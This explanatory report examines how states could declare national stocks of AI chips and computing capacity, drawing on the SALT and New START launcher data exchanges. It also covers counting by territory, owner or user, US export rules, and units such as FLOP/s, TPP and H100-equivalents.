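# Declaring National Stocks of AI Chips and Computing Capacity

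## What launcher counts did and what a chip declaration would copy

Under a proposed declaration of national AI chip stocks, one state would formally tell others how many AI chips it counts as its own on a given date, or how much computing those chips can do. The idea borrows from nuclear arms control. From the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, told each other how many missile silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers they had. These launcher counts became the common measure of the two arsenals. A chip declaration could accompany a limit on chips, or it could stand alone as a confidence-building measure, which is a step, such as exchanging data, that lowers suspicion between states without limiting what they may have.

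### AI chips and computing speed

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Examples include the H100 from the American company Nvidia and the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei. These chips work in large groups. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's commitments, describes the usual arrangement, in which chips and their memory sit on circuit boards inside servers, racks of servers make up a cluster, and a data centre houses the clusters.

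A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training produces or improves a model by having chips process a mass of data and gradually adjust the parameters. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. The same chip can usually do both jobs, whereas a missile silo has only one purpose.

Engineers measure both jobs in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations a chip can do each second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that a treaty could set its threshold as either a total (FLOP) or a speed (FLOP/s). An H100 reaches roughly 10^15 FLOP/s when it uses 16 bits for each number, so 1,000 of them reach 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1 EFLOP/s. Running at full speed for a day, which real jobs never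 quite do, those 1,000 chips would do about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A declaration of a stock can give the chips' speed but not the total, which depends on what the owner does with the chips and for how long.

### Why the treaties counted launchers

A launcher holds and fires a nuclear missile, which carries the warhead that explodes. Some people found it absurd that arms control started with the launcher, the part furthest from the explosion. *The SALT Process* (1979), a New Yorker essay by a member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, remarks that a silo is a hole in the ground and is dangerous mainly to someone who falls in.

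Mark Lowenthal, an analyst at the research service of the US Congress, explained in *The START Proposal* (1982) that the first treaty limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor. A satellite can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, and it has little chance of finding a spare missile in a shed. By the late 1970s, according to the senator's essay, either side could effectively count the other's loaded silos from above, and could establish the numbers of submarines, their launch tubes and long-range bombers without much trouble.

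That first treaty came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. *Interim Agreement* (1972), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, is the offensive half of SALT I. It barred both sides from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres) after 1 July 1972. A protocol capped launch tubes on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, so the counting depended on both sides' promises not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them. The American delegation added that it cared particularly about the yards where submarines were being fitted out.

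The ceilings were unequal on purpose. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the official history of the US defense secretary's office, gives 1,054 land-based missiles for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It explains the Soviet lead as compensation for American advantages in warhead numbers and accuracy, which the agreement did not limit. Both governments therefore knew from the start that the launcher total was a poor summary of strength, but they used it because they could count launchers.

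SALT II, which the two presidents signed in June 1979, added heavy bombers to the count and limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, a ceiling due to fall to 2,250. The United States never ratified it, though both governments said for some years that they would respect it.

### What the states told each other

SALT II came with an agreed data base. FAS (1979) reproduces its ten lines for each country, which cover launchers for land-based and submarine missiles, how many of those launchers held missiles with several warheads, heavy bombers, and a few categories with a count of zero. The two sides meant to update the figures at each session of the Standing Consultative Commission, where they argued about compliance.

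FAS's history of the SALT II negotiations records that the United States neither required the Soviet launcher data for verification nor relied on it. It got its information from satellites. The two sides exchanged data to show that they read the definitions the same way and would count the same things as launchers. A rival would probably have to rely more on a chip declaration, because it would start out knowing less about the other country's stock.

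Later treaties required more. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from Russia's Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, credits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the first exchange of full and detailed data, along with reliable checks that the weapons had been destroyed. START I, signed in 1991, limited missiles, warheads and launchers together. Article II, in the treaty text hosted by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, set overall ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on each side.

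New START, in force from February 2011, kept the routine. Twice a year, each government gave the other new figures, broken down by base and type of weapon. Between exchanges, it notified the other when, for example, a missile moved to another base or a launcher went out of service, and inspectors visited bases to check the declared figures against the weapons there. The public saw much less. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for FAS, complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that the first fact sheet had only six numbers, whereas extensive tables had been released in the START I years. A declaration can therefore give a rival the full figures while giving the public only a summary.

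### How slowly the totals moved

The table adds up the launchers and heavy bombers that each side declared. For New START it includes those not in active deployment.

| Date of data | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1978 | 2,284 | 2,504 | FAS |
| June 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 | FAS |
| February 2011 | 1,124 | 865 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| March 2012 | 1,040 | 881 | *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* |
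| March 2014 | 952 | 906 | State Department |

The 2011 figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. The 2012 and 2014 figures come from two official American fact sheets, both titled *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the second of them from the State Department. *New START Data* (Kristensen 2017) puts the American total at 800 by October 2017, exactly the treaty's limit. The government was deliberately reducing its total to meet a deadline, and the fall from 1,124 to 800 took more than six years, a rate of about 5 percent a year. The Russian total rose by less than 2 percent a year between 2011 and 2014.

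The totals changed even less in the 1970s. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 submarine tubes in 1967, according to FAS's *SALT 1*, and it declared the same two numbers in June 1979. For the Soviet Union, the OSD history gives 1,618 land-based missiles and the SALT I protocol took 740 submarine tubes as its starting point, for a total of 2,358. The Soviet Union declared 2,348 in 1979. Although its total barely changed, it had been replacing old silos with submarine tubes, one for one, as the protocol allowed.

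Launcher numbers had grown faster before the freeze. During the SALT I negotiations, the Soviet Union deployed about 200 ICBMs a year, going from around 1,000 to around 1,500. Even at that pace, a six-month-old count would have been off by a tenth at most.

### What the totals missed

The arsenals grew while the launcher totals stayed the same, because MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told the Senate in July 1979 that each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972 (the senator's essay quotes him). In the SALT II data, the Soviet launcher totals did not change between November 1978 and June 1979, but the number of Soviet launchers holding MIRVed missiles rose from 704 to 752.

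Launcher counts also left out throw weight, the payload a missile can lift, which roughly determines how many warheads, or how large a warhead, it can deliver. Lowenthal's paper puts the throw weight of the Soviet ICBM force at nearly 10 million pounds and the American at about 2.2 million. The Soviet Union had about a third more ICBM launchers than the United States on the 1979 figures, but its missiles could carry about four and a half times as much.

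The launcher count did not measure accuracy. James Schlesinger, defense secretary in 1974, dismissed the newest American submarine missile, the Poseidon, because its warheads were too small and too imprecise to destroy a hardened silo. According to the OSD history, he considered the 656 American submarine missiles nearly useless against Soviet silos, though the count included all of them. He wanted the talks to aim for rough equality in throw weight, which he considered closer to the real danger. Henry Kissinger and his staff preferred to use launchers and warheads, partly because the Soviets might agree to those.

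The Soviet Union exploited the same weakness when it modernised its missiles. SALT I allowed the two sides to replace missiles and to enlarge their silos by 10 to 15 percent. The Soviet Union then fitted a much bigger and more accurate missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos of the old SS-11. American satellites detected the change, and American diplomats protested. The Soviets replied that nothing in the agreement forbade it, and the senator concedes in the essay that they were right. This is the most relevant episode from the SALT years for an official counting chips, because installing a newer chip in an old server rack is very similar.

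Reloading was a separate worry. Some Soviet missiles, the SS-17 and SS-18, were "cold-launched", meaning that a mechanism lifted the missile out of the silo before its engine lit, which left the silo fit for another missile. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly Soviet crews could reload in wartime. If crews could reload quickly, each silo could launch two or more missiles, and the force included spare missiles that nobody was counting.

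### Counting rules as a repair

The negotiators dealt with MIRVs by adopting a set of presumptions. Under SALT II, once either side had tested a missile type with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. Once a launcher had held or fired such a missile, all launchers of its type counted too. Lowenthal explains that nobody could see inside a missile, so it was prudent to assume it carried the largest load anyone had seen it carry in a test. SALT II set separate ceilings for MIRVed launchers, the main one being 1,320, including bombers with long-range cruise missiles. It also banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of surplus ICBMs at launch sites.

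One rule completely banned the Soviet SS-16, an ICBM that appeared to share components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the treaty. The United States had asked for the ban because telling the two missiles' deployments apart would have been very difficult.

Counting every missile as if it carried the most warheads its type had been tested with makes cheating harder, but it overstates both sides' forces. Lowenthal worked out the effect for a proposed limit of 5,000 warheads. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 warheads. It had tested the type with seven, so the same missiles would count as 3,850. The 308 Soviet SS-18s carried 2,108 warheads by his figures and would count as 4,312. The rule also gives each side a reason to load every missile to the maximum, since the extra warheads would not raise its count.

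New START was more accurate because it counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles and used inspections to check the numbers. In the first data exchange, the United States had 882 deployed launchers to Russia's 521, a lead of almost 70 percent, but its lead in warheads was only 17 percent, at 1,800 to 1,537. The treaty still counted a bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) notes that the treaty also tracked missiles in storage without limiting them and left out short-range nuclear weapons.

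### The end of New START

The exchanges broke down before the treaty ended. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach, and the next month President Putin suspended Russian participation. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an arms control podcast, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

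By August, there had been no controls for half a year, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that the United States had said it was ready to use its "return potential", meaning spare room for warheads on existing missiles, and to convert some aircraft back to nuclear use. Mamrov (2026) reported this in *Гатилов* for Russian state television's news site. The account is partisan, but it raises the same worry people had in the 1970s, that extra warheads would not change the number of launchers.

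DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that at the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman still said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday". On 19 November, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. One of the four points in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) concerns nuclear weapons. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits and provides for no exchange of data. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, added that the declaration gave no time frame and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two. A chip declaration on the launcher model would therefore copy a practice that its inventors have given up for now.

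### Who has proposed counting chips

AI governance researchers have been designing chip inventories since at least 2023. The most common design is a registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and the entry is updated with each sale. The paper rates this as highly feasible within a year and lists several earlier proposals for it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start with manufacturers, who would report what they make and whom they sell it to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies start by giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and logging transfers, and share some aggregated information about their data centres.

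In all three, companies do most of the reporting. The closest proposal to the nuclear exchanges is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Each state would give an international body a register of its large chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. It would also have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, and could not destroy any without oversight. This follows the START pattern of data exchange, notification and supervised elimination quite closely. But the draft goes much further than a declaration, because it would also require states to gather the chips into declared facilities under monitoring.

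These are all proposals. No government appears to give another an inventory of its AI chips today, and the Shenzhen declaration does not mention AI.

### Five conditions for a chip declaration

Launcher counts lasted in some form for about fifty years, and their record suggests what a chip count would have to get right.

1. The object can be counted. Both sides need to agree on what one unit is and be able to find all of them. Silos were easy, being large, fixed and good for one purpose. Bombers were not: SALT II stuck for years on whether the Soviet Backfire was a heavy bomber or something smaller. An AI chip is a small object that sells by the hundred thousand and comes in many models.

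2. The count tracks capability. Launchers did this badly, and three decades of counting rules improved matters without finishing the job. What saved the measure was that a launcher set some upper bound, because a missile without one could not fly. A chip count would need a similarly firm link to the AI that a state can build and run.

3. The count stays valid between exchanges. At 5 percent a year, a six-month-old American total under New START was out by two or three percent. Twice-yearly updates were enough for launchers because launchers are slow to build and slow to scrap.

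4. A rival can check it. The SALT treaties counted only what satellites could see, and the parties agreed to leave it in view. Once the treaties reached for things under a roof or a nose cone, they needed inspectors. Chips spend their working lives under a roof.

5. Knowing the count calms the rivalry. Here the nuclear record is weakest. Perry credited SALT I with "getting the process started" and with little else on the offensive side. The OSD history relays the criticism that SALT made the arms race worse, since it put ceilings on launchers and left both sides free to fill them with better missiles. Lowenthal, writing ten years after SALT I, observed that people had originally seen verification partly as a way to build confidence, and that it had not worked out like that. It is possible that the rivalry would have been worse without the counts, and nobody can rerun the 1970s to find out.

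## Deciding which chips count as a state's own

Before counting, an official has to decide whose chips belong in the declaration. A state could count the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own anywhere, or the chips its companies use, including those rented from foreigners. The choice made no difference for missile launchers. Every Soviet silo was on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government owned and operated it. Missile submarines spent months in international waters, but it was still clear which state they belonged to.

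Companies own most AI chips, and they buy, install and rent them out across borders. If an American company owns chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese company, all three governments have some reason to count them.

### Counting by territory

Counting chips by territory suits governments' powers. A government can order anyone on its soil to report their chips, and in a crisis it can seize the chips or cut off their electricity. National totals can also be added together without double counting, because each chip is in only one country at a time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a rough idea of the result in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. They report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

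A rival can photograph the biggest data centres from above, as it could missile silos, but most chips are elsewhere. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, describes an Epoch AI survey of more than 60 very large sites that were running or under construction in July 2026. Their combined capacity was about 12 million H100-equivalents (the peak speed of 12 million Nvidia H100s), only about 27 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

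Counting chips by territory can mislead about who benefits from them. A small country with many foreign data centres would look like a leading AI power even if its own companies hardly used them, while the countries those data centres serve would look weaker than they are. For example, a territorial count would credit the UAE with all of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, but OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

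### Counting by owner

The best public figures are for ownership, and they come from Epoch AI, which derives them from chip makers' sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The total American share would be higher, since other American companies own chips too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and those of all Chinese companies together at just over 5 percent.

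The Chinese figure excluded smuggled chips, whose number is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates. One added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted, then allowed for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales. Combining the two gave 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world stock and would raise China's share to roughly 8 percent. Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to its ownership data at the end of April.

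Beijing would have to decide whether to declare these chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so an honest Chinese declaration could include them. But a large entry for Nvidia models that the United States has never allowed into China would confirm how much smuggling had succeeded, and would probably lead to tighter controls.

Even without smuggling, the ownership figures are uncertain. Two weeks before it added the smuggled chips, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as the whole Chinese stock in the original estimate. The data cover chips from only five makers, and a significant minority of the capacity belongs to unidentified "other" owners.

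Deciding who owns a data centre can also require judgement. Epoch AI assigns owners informally and warns that some of the capacity it credits to a technology company may belong partly to a property developer or outside investors. This is true of some data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and will be true of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. If foreign investors held half of such a site, an official would need a rule for splitting the chips between countries or assigning them all to one country.

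Lawyers have already run into this problem with US export controls. Since November 2023, the US has required a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its "ultimate parent" is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, confirmed in May that the requirement still applied. But the law firm Baker McKenzie points out in its commentary, *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that the bureau has never settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent.

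The chips of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, could be assigned to different states depending on the rule used. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia products between 2022 and 2025, and describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The chips in Malaysia are Malaysia's by territory, Singapore's by registered owner, possibly China's by ultimate owner, and largely China's by use. Some may no longer be in Malaysia. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

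### Counting by user

If the point of a declaration is to tell a rival what AI a country's companies can build, then it is most relevant to count chips by who uses them. Many leading developers own very little hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use. For these two developers, counting by user instead of owner hardly changes the national total, because the main cloud companies are American too.

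Whether chips used abroad count could greatly change China's total. TechSpot reported that Chinese companies were training models abroad on Nvidia chips such as the H100, which they could not legally import. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes negotiations to rent a newer generation of chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

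Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent from them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, estimated the possible range. American cloud providers held about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. After allowing for what American AI developers rented, the post concluded that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million. Chinese companies also owned about 2 million, including smuggled chips, so China's total could be between 2.7 million and 11 million if chips are counted by who uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used demand for AI in China to estimate a total of about 2.8 million, near the bottom of that range, though its author admits that the method involved a lot of guesswork.

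The user of a chip can also change faster than its owner or location. A rental contract can end within weeks, and the owner's government can force the owner to end it. Rented chips therefore add to what a country's companies can do in normal times, but the country could lose them in a crisis, when a rival would care most about its total.

### The American rule on remote access

Until recently, American export controls did not cover renting chips remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that its export regulations did not apply to cloud computing, a position the bureau confirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

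A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export law. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide that much to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

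The rule could make a count by user easier to compile, because Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies from the listed countries must now identify their end users. The US government could then know more than the Chinese government about what Chinese companies rent abroad.

The rule also treats American owners differently from others. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but qualifying companies with American headquarters are excluded if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states. An American company can therefore expand in Malaysia more freely than a Malaysian one can, as if the American company's chips there still counted partly as American.

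### One data centre, three totals

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with 50,000 H100s. It uses 30,000 itself and rents the other 20,000 to a Chinese company. The rented chips come to about 316 million TPP, 26 times the American limit, so supplying them would now require a licence. Assume the supplier has one. The table shows how many of the chips would count towards each country's total.

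| Counting rule | UAE | United States | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Owner | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| User | 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Any of the rules gives the right total if every state uses the same one. If each state chose its own rule, a state that wanted to look weak could pick the one that gave it the lowest number. If all three states wanted to look weak, the UAE would count by owner, the United States by territory and China by either rule, and none of them would declare any of the 50,000 chips. If all three wanted to look strong, they would declare 120,000 between them.

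Territory is probably the best basis for the main total, because a government can give orders about the chips on its territory and would keep them in a crisis. The declaration could also list, outside the total, the chips that the state's companies own abroad and the chips they rent abroad, both broken down by host country. In the example, the UAE would declare 50,000 chips, the United States would list the same 50,000 as owned abroad, and China would list 20,000 as rented abroad. Each government could compare its entry with the others'.

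### How powerful a chip has to be

The declaration also needs a lower limit, since phones and laptops contain processors that can run small AI models. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets one for individual chips, covering any with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,824, and the limit is about 30 percent of that.

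A chip designed or marketed for data centres can also fall under the rule with a score of only 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without this provision, a manufacturer could stay below the limit by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones.

Gaming cards are a difficult case. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores about 5,300 TPP by the company's published speeds, which puts it over the limit. A million of them would have the same total TPP as about 330,000 H100s. But most are in separate homes, and home internet connections are far too slow to combine them for training a large model. Counting them would inflate the state's total with computing capacity that is of little use for building such models.

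*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, avoids this problem by setting its limit for groups of chips. According to its commentary, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or are in servers whose connections to each other carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.

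Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so adding a third in the same building makes the group a covered cluster. Some smaller groups also qualify because of the memory test. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them are enough to form a covered cluster. A cluster of RTX 4090s would need 48 cards in one place to qualify, which excludes nearly every gamer but includes a company that fills a warehouse with gaming cards.

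| Limit | TPP | In H100s | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, 2023 | 4,800 | 0.3 | One chip |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 253,184 | 16 | One cluster |
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | 12,000,000 | about 760 | Computing that a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides to companies from listed countries |

The draft's limit is low because the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to do that much arithmetic, whereas 760 would need about 15 days. A simple declaration isn't meant to prevent secret training runs, so it could use a higher limit and spare universities and small companies the paperwork. But many small clusters could then go undeclared. A thousand clusters of 750 H100s would hold 750,000 chips, more than the central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. Owners might also split large clusters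 to avoid declaring them. The American rule tries to prevent this by adding together data centres that share work over a network, and a declaration would need a similar provision.

A reasonable rule would be to count every chip above 4,800 TPP in a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The TPP threshold will need revising as chips improve, since ordinary gaming cards already exceed it.

### Military and uninstalled chips

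A state's total should include its military clusters. The treaties counted launchers because they were military equipment. A declaration that left out military data centres would miss the chips that worry a rival most, and a government could shrink its total by moving civilian chips to an army base. According to the draft treaty's commentary, there are probably no large secret government AI facilities yet, but that may change. A state could keep some secrecy by including its military chips in the national total without listing their locations. Most processors inside drones and missiles would fall below the cluster limit.

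Uninstalled chips resemble the spare missiles that launcher counts left out, although a chip needs only a server, electricity and cooling to start work, and its owner may have all of those ready. Epoch AI generally counts a chip once its maker has delivered it to the immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Installing delivered chips in a data centre can then take weeks or months. Two countries with the same number of working chips could therefore declare different totals if one counted chips on delivery and the other on installation.

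Read literally, the draft treaty's definition would include a warehouse of boxed chips, since they are all in the same place. Under New START, states reported deployed launchers separately from the others. A chip declaration could be made clearer in the same way, with one figure for installed chips and another for chips in storage or transit.

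## Choosing the unit: number of chips, FLOP/s or memory bandwidth

After deciding which chips to include, an official has to choose a unit for the total. Two countries can look equal in one unit and far apart in another. Suppose two states each declare 1.5 million chips. State A has 1 million H100s and 0.5 million B200s, the H100's successor. State B has 1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C and 0.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits.

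| Chip | Owner | Number | Peak speed, 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | State A | 1,000,000 | 989 | 3.35 |
| B200 | State A | 500,000 | 2,250 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | State B | 1,000,000 | 800 | 3.2 |
| H20 | State B | 500,000 | 148 | 4.0 |

One TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can move between its memory and its processing units each second, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). Nvidia publishes figures for its own chips, but sources disagree about Huawei's. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains Epoch AI's sales estimates, reports that 800 TFLOP/s is the figure quoted most often for the 910C, while the research firm SemiAnalysis gives 780. Using the lower figure would reduce State B's total by 20 EFLOP/s, about as much as 20,000 H100s provide.

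| Unit | State A | State B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.0 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 2,114 EFLOP/s | 874 EFLOP/s | 2.4 |
| H100-equivalents | 2.14 million | 0.88 million | 2.4 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 33.8 billion | 14.0 billion | 2.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.35 million TB/s | 5.2 million TB/s | 1.4 |

### Number of chips

A chip count needs no technical data, but it gives an H20 the same weight as a B200, which is 15 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Chip counts also distort comparisons between companies. You et al. estimate that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so together they equaled about 1.7 million H100s.

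The two states would also need to agree on what counts as one chip. The B200 and 910C each have two pieces of silicon, or dies, in a single package, while the H100 and H20 have one. If the states counted dies, B would be ahead, with 2.5 million to A's 2 million. Nvidia announced a rack of its Rubin chips in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, but now calls it the NVL72, counting packages.

### Peak FLOP/s

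To get a total in FLOP/s, an official multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's peak speed and adds up the results. State A's H100s contribute 989 EFLOP/s and its B200s 1,125 EFLOP/s. State B gets 800 EFLOP/s from its 910Cs and only 74 EFLOP/s from its H20s. FLOP/s is the natural unit for training, which is mostly arithmetic. However, each chip has several peak speeds, and the official has to pick one.

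The first complication is precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Halving the bits usually lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data has to move, but it also increases rounding error. Developers have typically trained models with 16-bit numbers, and increasingly with 8-bit ones. They often run finished models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers.

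"Sparse" figures double the rated speed again. Nvidia's recent AI chips can skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The company's sparse ratings count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Few models have zeros in that pattern, so real jobs seldom run faster. Qualcomm (2025), another chip maker, calls the ordinary "dense" figure reliable and straightforward.

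The table applies Nvidia's different ratings to the same 1.5 million chips in State A.

| Rating | H100 (TFLOP/s) | B200 (TFLOP/s) | State A's total (EFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 2,250 | 2,114 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,229 |
| Fewest bits each chip supports, dense | 1,979 (8-bit) | 9,000 (4-bit) | 6,479 |
| Fewest bits each chip supports, sparse | 3,958 (8-bit) | 18,000 (4-bit) | 12,958 |

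State A could therefore multiply its total by six without adding any chips. If State A declared the highest figure and State B declared dense 16-bit speed, A would seem to have almost 15 times B's computing capacity.

If the states agreed to count 8-bit operations, they would still have to settle whether the 910C's qualify. Its 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, so strictly speaking its operations are not FLOP. You et al. found no published 8-bit speed for the chip and assumed it was double the 16-bit speed. On that assumption, State B has about 1,750 EFLOP/s, and State A still has 2.4 times as much. If the rules excluded whole-number operations, the 910Cs would count at their 16-bit speed, which would reduce B's total to about 950 EFLOP/s and raise the ratio to 4.5. All four chips support dense 16-bit arithmetic, so that is the safest basis for comparing these two states.

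Even then, an operation may accomplish more on some chips than on others. *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a chip from the South Korean company FuriosaAI. The chip works on larger blocks of numbers than a standard chip, and the essay argues that each of its FLOP gets more done per unit of data. This matters little for A and B, whose chips have fairly conventional designs, but it could matter for a state that relied on unusual ones.

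### H100-equivalents

At 16 bits, a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, a 910C as 0.81 and an H20 as 0.15. A total in H100-equivalents is easier to picture than one in EFLOP/s, which is probably why researchers like it, but it contains no extra information and doesn't show which precision was used. The estimates by You et al. use each chip's fastest rating at 8 bits or more. If they allowed 4-bit ratings, a B200 would count as 4.5 H100s instead of 2.3.

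### Total processing performance

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, which largely cancels out differences in precision. The law uses dense speeds, counts whole-number operations too, and takes the highest result if a chip can work at several precisions. A B200 scores 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 at 16 bits, 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 at 8 bits and 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 at 4 bits. TPP is harder to manipulate than a FLOP/s figure with no fixed precision, because a manufacturer can't raise it merely by advertising a lower precision.

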